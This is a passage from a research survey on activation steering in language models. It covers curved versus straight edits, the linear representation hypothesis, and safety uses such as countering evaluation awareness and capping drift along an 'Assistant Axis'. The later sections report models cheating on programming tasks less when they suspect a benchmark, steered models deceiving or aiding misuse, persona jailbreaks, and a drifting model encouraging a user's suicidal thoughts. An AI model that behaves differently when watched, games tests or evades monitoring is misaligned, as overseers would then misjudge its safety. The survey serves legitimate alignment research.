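An adaptive rule can also cause collapse. Vogels and colleagues tested an earlier method, MERA, which steers harder the further an activation falls short of a threshold. They set that threshold on a dataset of spam messages and reused it for every task. On the refusal task with Llama 3.1 8B, MERA raised perplexity to 27.5, compared with 5.0 for a fixed strength of 1, and removed the target behaviour from every answer that had originally shown it.

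### Images that hold and then jump

Intermediate states are easier to see in pictures. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (October 2026), Butt, Skierś and colleagues steered the image generator FLUX.1 through ordered attributes, such as hair that goes from straight to slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. They generated all five pictures from the same random noise, so that little else changed, and recorded the activations for each.

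The three middle attributes lay well away from the line between the first and the last. On a scale where 0 means on the line and 1 means at right angles to it, they always scored above 0.4 and usually above 0.7. As a straight edit got stronger, the hair stayed straight and then suddenly became curly, and a young face turned directly into an old one. A curve fitted through all five attributes produced wavy hair and middle-aged faces in between.

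This pattern resembles the activation plateaus in language models. A sharp border between regions could therefore produce the jump even if the activations did not lie on a curve. But the curved path reached the intermediate states in the same generator, so the choice of path mattered.

Butt and colleagues tested straight and curved edits fairly, fitting both to the same five attributes and choosing the best strength for each attribute separately. They compared the steered pictures with prompted ones using FID, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ. In the fastest version of the generator, FID was 47.9 for straight edits and 28.6 for curved ones. The benefit of curved edits depended on the concept. Human age lay close to a line, and straight edits reached the target age. For facial expression, straight edits moved the picture slightly away from the neutral face it should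 have passed through.

To test steering beyond the known points, the researchers in this study also fitted both methods to the first three attributes and steered toward all five. FID rose to 89.1 for straight edits and 61.7 for curved ones, so curved edits still did better, but they did worse than straight edits fitted to the whole range. Outside the fitted range, the formula for the curve reduces to one smooth function multiplied by a fixed weight in each dimension, which gives a straight path in a new direction. Curved edits may do better there because their final direction is better, not because they keep bending.

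### What each method needs, and the case for straight edits

A curve requires information that a steering vector does not. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out that the spline needs a label for every activation, the correct order of the labels and a decision about whether they form a loop. Their method avoids these requirements by using a small network that learns from differences between the model's outputs and needs only a list of possible answers. On the same four tasks, it reduced the deviation from natural outputs by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but did worse than the existing methods for letters and ages.

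| Method | Needed in advance | Treatment of straight edits in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vector | Two contrasting sets of texts and a strength | – |
| Spline (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Labelled averages, their order, and whether they form a loop | Same endpoints; months and ages also differ outside the fitted directions |
| Learned geometry (Oozeer and colleagues) | A list of possible answers and a trained network | Same four tasks |
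| Curveball (Raval and colleagues) | Thousands of contrasting examples and kernel settings | No equivalent search over settings; edit lengths not matched |
| Angle and length (Aparin and Gaintseva) | A steering vector, a target cosine and a length factor | Cosines matched |
| Adaptive strength (Vogels and colleagues) | The average and spread of the target activations | Two fixed strengths for all models and tasks |
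| Image curve (Butt and colleagues) | Five ordered prompts per concept, each run with hundreds of noise samples | Same data; strength chosen for each attribute |

The main practical argument for straight edits is that they need much less preparation. A curved edit requires collecting examples and fitting a new surface for every model, layer and concept. The extra computation while the model runs matters less. Curveball compares each new activation with up to about 2,000 stored ones, which takes thousands of times as much arithmetic as the addition in a straight edit, but in a model with a billion parameters this is still only about 1% of the computation needed to produce a token.

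Some failures of straight steering may come from errors in the steering vector, and correcting the vector may be simpler than steering along a curve. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* uses "curvature" in a different sense, to mean how quickly the effect on behaviour changes when the vector changes slightly. Removing a vector's sensitive component improved the generated text and reduced this curvature by a median factor of four, while the path stayed straight. Steering along the sensitive directions alone moved between 53% and 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the condition.

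For a two-sided trait such as refusal, a curved edit may be no different from a straight one. If researchers have only the average activation for refusing and the average for complying, a natural cubic spline through those two points is a straight line. The spline can bend only if they also collect examples in between, such as answers that comply in part or refuse with an explanation. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy to future work, and note that researchers may not be able to read the geometry of such traits from the next token, as they can for weekdays.

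## What the limits imply for the linear representation hypothesis

Editing activations along a straight line can skip Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday, shift the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on some prompts, or ruin the output. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) presents steering as an application of the linear representation hypothesis, but a failed edit is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, and a successful edit is weaker evidence for it. Explaining why requires a more exact statement of the hypothesis.

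### Park and colleagues' formal version

Park, Choe and Veitch start with the vector γ that the model stores for each vocabulary token and uses at its last step to compute that token's logit. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarises the condition for linearity, which is that the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on must all point the same way, though their lengths may vary.

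The direction that measures a concept is generally not the best one to add. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the stored vectors of a female and a male word differ by (1, 0), and those of a formal and an informal word by (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of both the female word and the formal word by 1. Adding (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0), raises the log-odds of the female word by the same amount but leaves those of the formal word unchanged.

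Park and colleagues resolve this by measuring angles with a different inner product, the causal inner product. Under it, the measuring direction and the adding direction are the same, and concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. An edit of any strength then changes only the concept it targets. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* writes this condition as Pr(z | ℓ + αv) = Pr(z | ℓ), where ℓ is the activation and z is an unrelated concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats it as an ideal case in which steering would have no side effects.

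Lee and colleagues stress that the proof covers only the last activation, whereas most experimenters edit the middle of the model. Their survey also finds that experiments don't match the theory, because studies report the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in middle layers, and exceptions to linearity most often at the last layer. Perpendicular concept directions are weak support for the hypothesis too, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

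### Breakdown when every concept is a direction

Even if a model represents every concept exactly as a direction, strengthening an edit makes probabilities level off, lets some words overtake others in probability, and eventually removes the prompt's influence on the output. Saturation, reversal and collapse therefore don't refute the linear representation hypothesis.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims that researchers often conflate. The first is that a linear readout can recover a concept from a model's natural activations, and the second is that the rest of the model uses that representation to produce its output. Breakdown bears mainly on the second claim. A very large edit tests how later layers handle inputs unlike any in training, and a concept can be perfectly readable from natural activations however those layers respond.

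Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Track Your Tangent Space* that, under certain conditions, a network's behaviour on natural activations doesn't determine how it responds when an edit moves its activations away from them. To demonstrate this, they trained a small add-on for Llama-3.2 3B that left its predictions for a sentence about fruit flies and bananas almost unchanged. They then examined the model with a tool that interprets an activation by averaging the effects of small changes to it. "Banana" had dropped to 83rd place in the results, and the unrelated word "toaster" had risen to first. Two models can therefore write nearly the same text but react differently to the same edit, so the strength at which an edit breaks one of them is weak evidence of how either represents concepts.

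Failures at strengths between 0 and 1 are better evidence against the hypothesis, because those edits stay between the two averages that define the vector. Braun lists several properties people may mean when they call a concept linear, including that the same direction works in every context. If an edit at a strength of 1 moves the model's behaviour the wrong way on some prompts, that counts against this property. A poor estimate of the right direction would produce the same result, so the experimenter has to rule that out before counting the result against the hypothesis.

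### Success on a curved surface

Any smooth response looks linear over a short enough distance. If f is the log-odds of the target answer, and g is its rate of change along v at the starting activation, then

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αg

with an error that grows roughly as α². This is true even of a network with no concept directions at all, so a straight response curve over a small range is almost no evidence for the hypothesis. It would be more telling if the same vector had the same effect g from many different starting points.

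For example, the days of the week could be represented as evenly spaced points on a flat circle, with the vector from Monday to Tuesday used to mean "one day later". Adding that vector to Monday gives exactly Tuesday. Adding it to Thursday moves the activation backwards, about a third of the way towards Wednesday, because the vector points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday (a cosine of −0.90). An experimenter who tested only Monday would report a success and miss the anti-steerable inputs that testing the whole week would reveal.

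A vector can also steer a model without being the direction the model uses. Braun's vectors for the same behaviour, built from different prompt formats, had cosines as low as 0.07 and yet steered about equally well overall. They can't all be the model's own direction, though each might have a component along it. If two vectors are equally aligned with that direction and otherwise unrelated, a cosine of 0.07 between them means that each has a cosine of about 0.26 with it. That could be enough to steer the model, but 93% of each vector's squared length would lie in other directions.

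*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* finds a similar gap in well-known work on refusal by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They added a difference-of-means vector to activations, an edit that depends on the vector's length. In other tests they removed each activation's component along that vector, which depends only on its direction. Both edits worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction, although the edits test different claims. Removal is arguably the more informative test, because an added vector can produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, whereas removal acts only on what the activation already contains.

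### Circles and the flat-subspace reply

Most evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept is a direction, comes from studying how networks arrange concepts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. They scored 1,000 clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions from GPT-2 on how closely each met this definition. Three of the 28 highest-ranked clusters represent weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in a circle.

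They then tested whether models use such circles by asking questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. When they tried points all over the plane in Mistral, the results suggested that the angle around the circle encodes the day.

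This is strong evidence that some concepts are not single directions. The usual reply is that a circle still lies in a flat plane. Engels and colleagues accept this in a footnote. They call their features linear because a flat subspace of a few dimensions contains them, and mean by "non-linear" only that one dimension is not enough. Chris Olah of Anthropic has argued that representing concepts as directions matters more to the hypothesis than one-dimensionality does, according to Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*.

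Allowing a feature to span "a few dimensions" preserves the hypothesis but weakens it. Any seven points, including the representations of the seven days of the week, fit into a flat subspace of six dimensions, so the claim can be tested only if "a few" has a definite limit. Even if the days lie in a plane, that doesn't justify the usual method of steering by adding one fixed vector, because no single vector in the plane shifts every starting day to a later one.

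### Concepts stored by size

Csordás and colleagues found a counterexample that the flat-subspace reply doesn't cover. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a single vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks used the same directions for every position in the sequence and stored the symbol at each position at a different scale, much as the digits of 372 stand for hundreds, tens and units, whereas a linear solution would give each position its own subspace. The researchers call this an onion representation, because reading an inner layer means first peeling off the outer ones.

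To test it, they subtracted the old symbol's vector at the scale for its position, added the new symbol's vector at the same scale, and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. They compared this with swapping a linear subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols. These are the success rates by size of network:

| Edit | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
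|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled symbol vectors | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated 95% and 97% of unedited sequences correctly, so a failure to learn the task doesn't explain why the linear edits failed. This refutes the claim that neural networks store everything as directions. It is much weaker evidence about language models, since the task was artificial and the networks used linear subspaces once they had enough room. Normalisation in a transformer wouldn't prevent a code based on relative magnitudes, because it rescales the whole vector and keeps the ratios between its parts. If a transformer used such a code, steering along the same direction could change one item at a low strength and a different item at a high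 one, which would distinguish it from a linear code.

If "feature" is defined loosely enough, the definition can fit any counterexample. A comment on the LessWrong essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* accepts that a mechanism that is hard to express through directions would count as evidence against the hypothesis, but adds that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue it. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues want every claim to specify the model, layer, feature, data and largest error allowed in the linear readout.

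A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for the player's own and the opponent's pieces reached 99%. A steering vector may likewise fail because the model stores the target concept in another form.

### Directions with a threshold

Activation plateaus raise a different possibility, that a concept is a direction but the model hardly responds to small edits along it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a ring through the seven days and moved a weekday's activation around it in equal steps. At layer 2, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, the response was smoother.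 The regions where the output changed slowly also extended inward and outward from each day, like spokes.

Gupta and colleagues then checked whether anything occupied the gaps between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a straight "late minus early" direction outside the ring's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, activations moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre along one of the spokes, rather than moving around the ring.

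These results fit the idea that features are directions better than the circle alone would suggest. Each day has its own direction from the centre, distance along it reflects confidence, and the time of day has a separate direction almost at right angles to the circle. However, the model's response does not change in proportion to the distance moved from one day towards the next. A model could form linear representations, in Lee and colleagues' terms, and still use them non-linearly.

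Weekdays may be a special case, because they are discrete and each has its own token. Leaving weekday words out of the output measure shrank the staircase pattern but did not remove it. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural states. A trait that comes in degrees, such as politeness, might produce no steps.

### Geometry, tangent spaces and approximate linearity

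Wurgaft and colleagues draw the boldest conclusion from the failures of straight edits, arguing that researchers should look for the right geometry to steer along instead of the right direction. They attribute incoherent text and side effects to treating a curved space as flat. In their framework, straight steering is the special case in which the space is flat. Their best evidence is that paths optimised to match natural outputs bent toward the curve that natural activations follow. But curvature isn't needed to explain collapse at high strengths, and Gupta and colleagues argue that the smooth weekday results depend on steering close to the output, where activations translate almost directly into logits.

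Another of their experiments used a network trained to predict video of a car in a valley. Distances between outputs correlated at 0.99 with distances along the activation curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers calculated those outputs from how far each activation lay from the average activation for each position of the car, which built in much of the agreement.

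Mackey and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of an activation is linear. The tangent space at an activation is the set of directions in which natural activations can vary nearby. If a concept is a direction c and the activation contains 3c, changing the amount of the concept moves the activation along c, so 3c lies in the tangent space. If activations instead lie on a circle centred on zero, an activation can only move at right angles to its own position, so no part of it lies in the tangent space. Splitting an activation into a tangent part and a perpendicular part therefore roughly separates linear concepts from curved ones.

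The split worked well in a small network trained to reproduce a list of eight numbers and to add numbers modulo 53, which it did using circles. With only the tangent part, the network could still reproduce the list, but its addition fell to chance. It could still add with only the perpendicular part, but it reproduced the list badly.

The researchers tested how well the tangent and perpendicular parts of a language model's activation each revealed the words relevant to a task. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part matched or beat the whole activation on all six sets of tests. The other two models gave different results on arithmetic. In OLMo-2 7B, the perpendicular part beat the whole activation, and in Llama-3.2 3B, each part alone did worse than the whole.

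In this account, linearity is tested at each activation, but it can still hold over long distances, since a true concept direction would pass the test wherever the concept is present. The method is approximate because some curved concepts leak into the tangent part and the result depends on which point counts as zero. The language-model results come from reading activations, so they don't show how far an edit along a tangent direction would keep working.

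Ostermann and colleagues rely on the weakest version of the hypothesis. They accept approximate or local linearity, so they require only that adding a vector has a predictable effect at some point in the model. This fits how experimenters work, searching for a layer and a strength that succeed, but it also makes successful steering only weak evidence for the hypothesis. Their premise that steering works robustly across models and tasks is disputable, because Tan and colleagues found many prompts on which steering shifted behaviour in the wrong direction.

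### Telling the possibilities apart

A model might represent a given trait along the same direction in every context (linear everywhere). The direction might instead hold among similar contexts and change gradually between different kinds of context (linear nearby). Or there might be no consistent direction, with edits working by pushing the model from one state into another (not linear but steerable). Measuring the effects of small edits in log-odds is the best way to distinguish these cases, because large edits make the response nonlinear in all three.

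| Observation | Linear everywhere | Linear nearby | Not linear but steerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors built separately from different kinds of context | Agree, apart from noise | Agree for similar contexts and diverge for dissimilar ones | Show no consistent pattern |
| Effect of the same small edit from many starting points | The same | Changes gradually and may reverse | Near zero in some places and large in others |
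| Edit halfway between two averages | About half the change in log-odds | About half if the averages are close, unpredictable if they are far apart | Little change or nearly all of it |
| Removing the direction from natural activations | Weakens the trait in every context | Weakens it only in similar contexts | Often leaves it intact |

The weekdays lie on a flat circle, which is roughly linear over short distances. The "one day later" vectors from neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, while those from days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. An experimenter could look for the same gradual turn in traits such as refusal by sorting prompts by topic or tone, building a vector from each group and comparing the vectors' directions. Building two vectors from separate halves of each group would show how much of the disagreement between groups is noise.

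Braun's seven vectors per behaviour could be a case of "not linear but steerable", or they could share one true direction. Steering with only the component common to all seven would help distinguish these possibilities. If that component worked at least as well as the full vectors and moved fewer prompts the wrong way, a single direction would be the better explanation.

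## Relying on linear edits for safety

A developer can use a steering vector without knowing whether a trait is a single direction, as long as they have measured what the edit does. How much they need to measure depends on what the edit is for. Developers have used edits to change how a model treats its users, to examine a model before release, and to keep its activations within their usual range.

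### What each use needs from the response curve

An edit in a deployed model has to cope with requests that the developer never thought of. It doesn't matter much whether the response is exactly proportional to strength, but one setting has to work on nearly every input. Suppose that input i needs a strength of at least aᵢ for the edit to work, and that the output starts to degrade at bᵢ. A fixed strength suits all inputs only if

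max(aᵢ) < min(bᵢ)

A fixed edit strength can fail on some inputs even when the averages suggest it is safe. If the edit needs a strength of 1.0 on average to work, and the model's output degrades at 2.5 on average, then 1.5 seems safe. But if one input needs 2.2 and the output for another degrades at 1.8, no fixed strength works for both. For anti-steerable inputs, no positive strength works.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is an unusual case because the edit was meant to make some answers worse. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic listed steering vectors among the methods it could use to limit the model's help with building highly capable AI, such as designing training infrastructure, and it did not tell users when a limit applied. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records that Anthropic soon revised this policy. When an edit is hidden,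 a user who gets a poor answer to a harmless question can't tell whether the edit caused it, so the developer can't rely on complaints to find such errors.

In a test before release, no customer sees the steered output, so some loss of fluency is acceptable, but the result is hard to interpret. A tester might try to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested to see whether it then behaves worse. A model too damaged to carry out a harmful plan will look safe, so the edit must be strong enough to remove the suspicion but weak enough to leave the model's knowledge and planning intact.

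Limiting drift depends least on the response staying linear, because the edit does nothing while an activation is in its normal range and otherwise moves it back toward values that the model produces by itself. But the developer needs a good estimate of the normal range for every kind of input.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a programming task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. In log-odds, the two drops are about 1.9 and 0.2. This was a quick experiment with one very obvious hint, but a tester who saw only the 7% would badly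 underestimate how often the model cheats.

Steering can help investigate what underlies such behaviour, and Anthropic has used it in several system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release, including the 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes two kinds of vector from that assessment. Some were sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", which had become more active during training. Others came from pairs of statements, one that a scenario was fictional and one that it was real. Steering with these vectors made the model mention tests less often and sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses.

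Anthropic also inhibited these representations in Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, it combined the method with automated audits of the model's behaviour, scenarios that tempt an agent to act against its operators, tests of deception and sycophancy, and LAB-Bench, a test of biology knowledge. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the main finding that, in the audits, the steered model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while the other evaluations changed little.

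Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in ordinary tests. Alternatively, the model might recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, so steering would disable a defence that also works outside tests. thezvi remarks that it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same representations become active when real users make harmful requests. If they do, the steered model may predict behaviour in real use less well than the unsteered one.

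In April 2026, Anthropic found that similar steering made Claude Mythos Preview behave slightly worse, and that it increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. The Opus 4.7 system card seems to be the latest with a clear result of this kind. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

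The system cards for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September list no separate section on inhibiting evaluation awareness. For both models, Anthropic instead relied on a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude-based investigator that used these translations to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. The investigator worked mainly on transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged.

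cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point. The card reports that evaluation awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But it gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a translated activation can suggest that a model suspects a test, but finding out what the suspicion does requires changing it and comparing the results.

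### Unrelated vectors as controls

A model may behave worse under steering because it has lost evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is being tested, or simply because the edit disturbed it. Testers therefore repeat the experiment with random vectors or with vectors for unrelated concepts. The news site gentic.news reports that a replication on GLM-5, an open-weight model, casts doubt on this control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran scenarios such as blackmail and found that vectors for unrelated concepts, including one about where to place things on a shelf, also affected the model's behaviour.

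Models respond more to concept directions than to random ones, so a random vector of the same length probably understates how much any meaningful edit would change the model's behaviour. A vector for an unrelated concept is a better comparison, but it may overlap with honesty, caution or some other trait that affects the result.

The solution is to use many unrelated vectors as controls instead of one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 7% of unsteered runs and 30% of runs with the awareness vector, and that 20 unrelated vectors of the same length give an average of 20%. Then 13 of the 23 percentage points could come from disturbance alone. If the awareness vector were no different from the other 20, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of having the largest effect. With only one or two controls, that chance would be 1 in 2 or 1 in 3, so the comparison would be weak evidence.

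Testers can also check the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua and his collaborators have trained models to act differently in evaluations. A successful edit would make such a model behave as it does when it doesn't suspect a test. The Fable 5.2 result suggests a similar check, in which testers keep the line about a benchmark in the prompt and see whether steering raises the cheating rate from 7% back toward 34%. They would still need to show that unrelated vectors don't have the same effect, since anything that makes the model careless might also make it cheat more.

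Damage from steering is hard to rule out, even with an ability test. A steered model may score lower on a biology exam because the edit impaired its knowledge, or higher because the unsteered model was hiding what it knew, as some models might do when they suspect a test of dangerous capabilities. The two effects could also cancel out and leave the score unchanged. Testers would do better to add tasks on which the model has no reason to hold back, such as summarising a news article, and use them to set the highest acceptable steering strength. The safety scenarios need a similar check, because a steered model may fail to carry out blackmail only because it can no longer keep track of its instructions.

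### When the model notices the edit

Steering can also reduce a model's spoken evaluation awareness while having much less effect on the unspoken kind, as thezvi reports for Opus 4.6. A tester who counted only remarks such as "this looks like a test" would overestimate how well the edit had worked.

The edit might even give the model a new clue that it is in an experiment. The concept-injection experiments found that some models can report that someone has altered their activations. Those reports were unreliable, and the model had been told that an edit was possible, so it isn't clear how often models would notice an edit in an ordinary audit. If a model doesn't mention an edit, that is also only weak evidence that it didn't notice one. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model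 may be harder to monitor.

A model can notice an edit without resisting it. Later layers often shrink an injected vector, but they also correct ordinary activations in unedited models, so this damping is not evidence of a deliberate defence. It would be more worrying if a model returned to its original behaviour halfway through an answer while the edit was still being applied. To check whether damping caused the return, a tester could measure how much of the added vector remains at later layers for each token. If that amount stays constant while the behaviour returns to normal, damping is not the cause, and the tester could then look in the model's reasoning for signs that it was correcting itself.

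### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes activation capping, which changes an activation only if it has moved too far from the model's usual role as a helpful assistant.

To find a direction called the Assistant Axis, researchers instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded each model's activations as it answered 240 questions. The axis is the model's average activation in its default role minus its average activation across the characters it fully adopted.

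The researchers first used the axis for ordinary steering. Qwen, playing an economist, normally named its developer when asked where it came from. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With a stronger edit, it urged the user to go out and find the answer in order to be free. The other two models also became theatrical and mystical at high strengths, so the edit changed the kind of character they played as well as how far they were from the Assistant.

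Models drift along this axis even without an edit. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on the length of the conversation.

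Capping applies this formula to the activation h at each chosen layer:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If τ is 10, an activation at 4 moves up to 10, and one at 12 doesn't change. Adding a fixed 6 would also move the first activation to 10, but it would push the second to 18.

Lu and colleagues tried four values of τ and several ranges of layers. The best τ was the 25th percentile of all the positions they recorded. Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several neighbouring layers, and the best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

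Without activation capping, jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the jailbreak. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. In one simulated conversation, an uncapped Llama model drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

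These are good results for such a simple edit, but they fall well short of a complete defence. Between 65% and 89% of the jailbreaks worked before the edit, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35% working. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings using scores on these same tests, so the balance between safety and ability could be slightly worse on new ones.

The chosen τ is close to the average position of ordinary Assistant answers. If those answers are spread evenly around their average, capping edits about half of them, rather than only unusual ones. The ability tests are reassuring, but they don't cover fiction or role-play. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, so capping might make a model worse at writing in character.

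Position on the axis is also an imperfect measure of danger. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all the characters, a model's position after one answer correlated with how often it answered a harmful question in the next turn (r = 0.39 to 0.52), which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation.

### A safe range can move

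A range that is safe in one setting may be unsafe in another, such as a different language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, published in November 2026, found that capping settings calibrated on English did not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. For each language, the paper compares the model's average default activation with the English minimum, averaging the difference over layers 46 to 53. A negative difference means that capping would change the model's ordinary behaviour in that language, while a large positive one means that the model could drift a long way before capping had any effect.

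The free-text experiments showed that the safe range of a fixed addition also changes with the prompt and the length of the conversation. A developer who calibrated an edit on short English questions would therefore have to calibrate it again before deploying it for counselling in Portuguese.

A new version of a model can also change the range in which edits stay linear. The line about a benchmark affected Fable 5.2 far more than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic released them only about two months apart. That line changed the prompt, not the activations, but an edit meant to cancel its effect would have needed a very different strength in each model.

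### Effects on other safeguards

Edits can also change traits that nobody meant to change. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* concerns a vector that makes a model act as if an automated system will grade its work. A reader who repeated the experiment split the vector into a part about who evaluates the work and a part about the criterion, then scored the steered model on several traits:

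| Vector, at a strength of 0.3 | Agreeableness | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 34 | 21 | 19 |
| Automated grading | 62 | 34 | 30 | 33 |
| Evaluator part only | 68 | 44 | 37 | 42 |
| Criterion part only | 70 | 27 | 21 | 13 |
| Random | 78 | 31 | 23 | 24 |

The full vector raised power-seeking by 14 points, while a random vector raised it by 5, so disturbance alone probably explains only part of the change. The evaluator part raised it by 23 points and the criterion part lowered it by 6, so a single vector can contain parts that change the same trait in opposite directions. The reader described the work as rushed, and a single random vector is a weak control. The result still suggests a risk for tests of evaluation awareness, because a vector for "someone is grading this" may carry other traits, and removing them could change the model's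 behaviour for reasons unrelated to awareness.

Herbster and colleagues note evidence that steering can compromise unrelated behaviours. Edits made for harmless purposes can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so a developer who adds an edit for warmth or brevity should repeat the safety tests.

The *SteeringControl* benchmark (2025) uses 17 datasets to score both the behaviour an edit targets and other behaviours it might affect. But it doesn't check whether the model's text stays coherent, as Herbster and colleagues point out, so gibberish could pass as safe.

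### The case for using edits anyway

Other methods share these problems. Prompts also have side effects, and fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the new data is harmless. An edit is worth using if it adds protection that the alternatives don't and its drawbacks are acceptable.

The best evidence that it can comes from the honesty vector of Herbster and colleagues. They built it from just 50 scenarios in which a model had to admit or conceal a mistake. The vector then improved honesty in quite different situations:

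- It raised scores on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.
- It reduced deception among several models playing the game Among Us, in which some players must hide their role.
- It doubled the rate at which investigators discovered hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into a model.
- It restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task.

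The last two cases are the most useful for safety because the problem was in the model's weights, where a filter on users' prompts would not have found it. They also suggest that even an edit that works only some of the time can help an auditor uncover important hidden behaviour, because the auditor can check each confession independently.

Edits add little computation. In Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 values each, capping activations in 16 layers takes about half a million arithmetic operations per token. The model needs about 140 billion, so the edits add less than one part in 100,000. Finding the direction takes more work, but the developer does it only once for each model.

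A developer can also switch an edit off and get back exactly the same weights, which is harder after fine-tuning. Switching it off doesn't change answers that users have already received, and steered text earlier in a conversation continues to influence later answers.

A developer can also use the same direction for monitoring. Capping already measures an activation's position on the Assistant Axis, so the developer could log that position and send conversations with large corrections to a human reviewer. Frequent corrections would show where the model needs more training. Capping could reduce harm, alongside other protections, while the developer prepares a new version.

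### Evidence for a reliability claim

Before calling an edit reliable, a developer should state the model version, vector, layers, token positions, strength, languages and conversation lengths they tested, ideally giving strength as a fraction of activation length.

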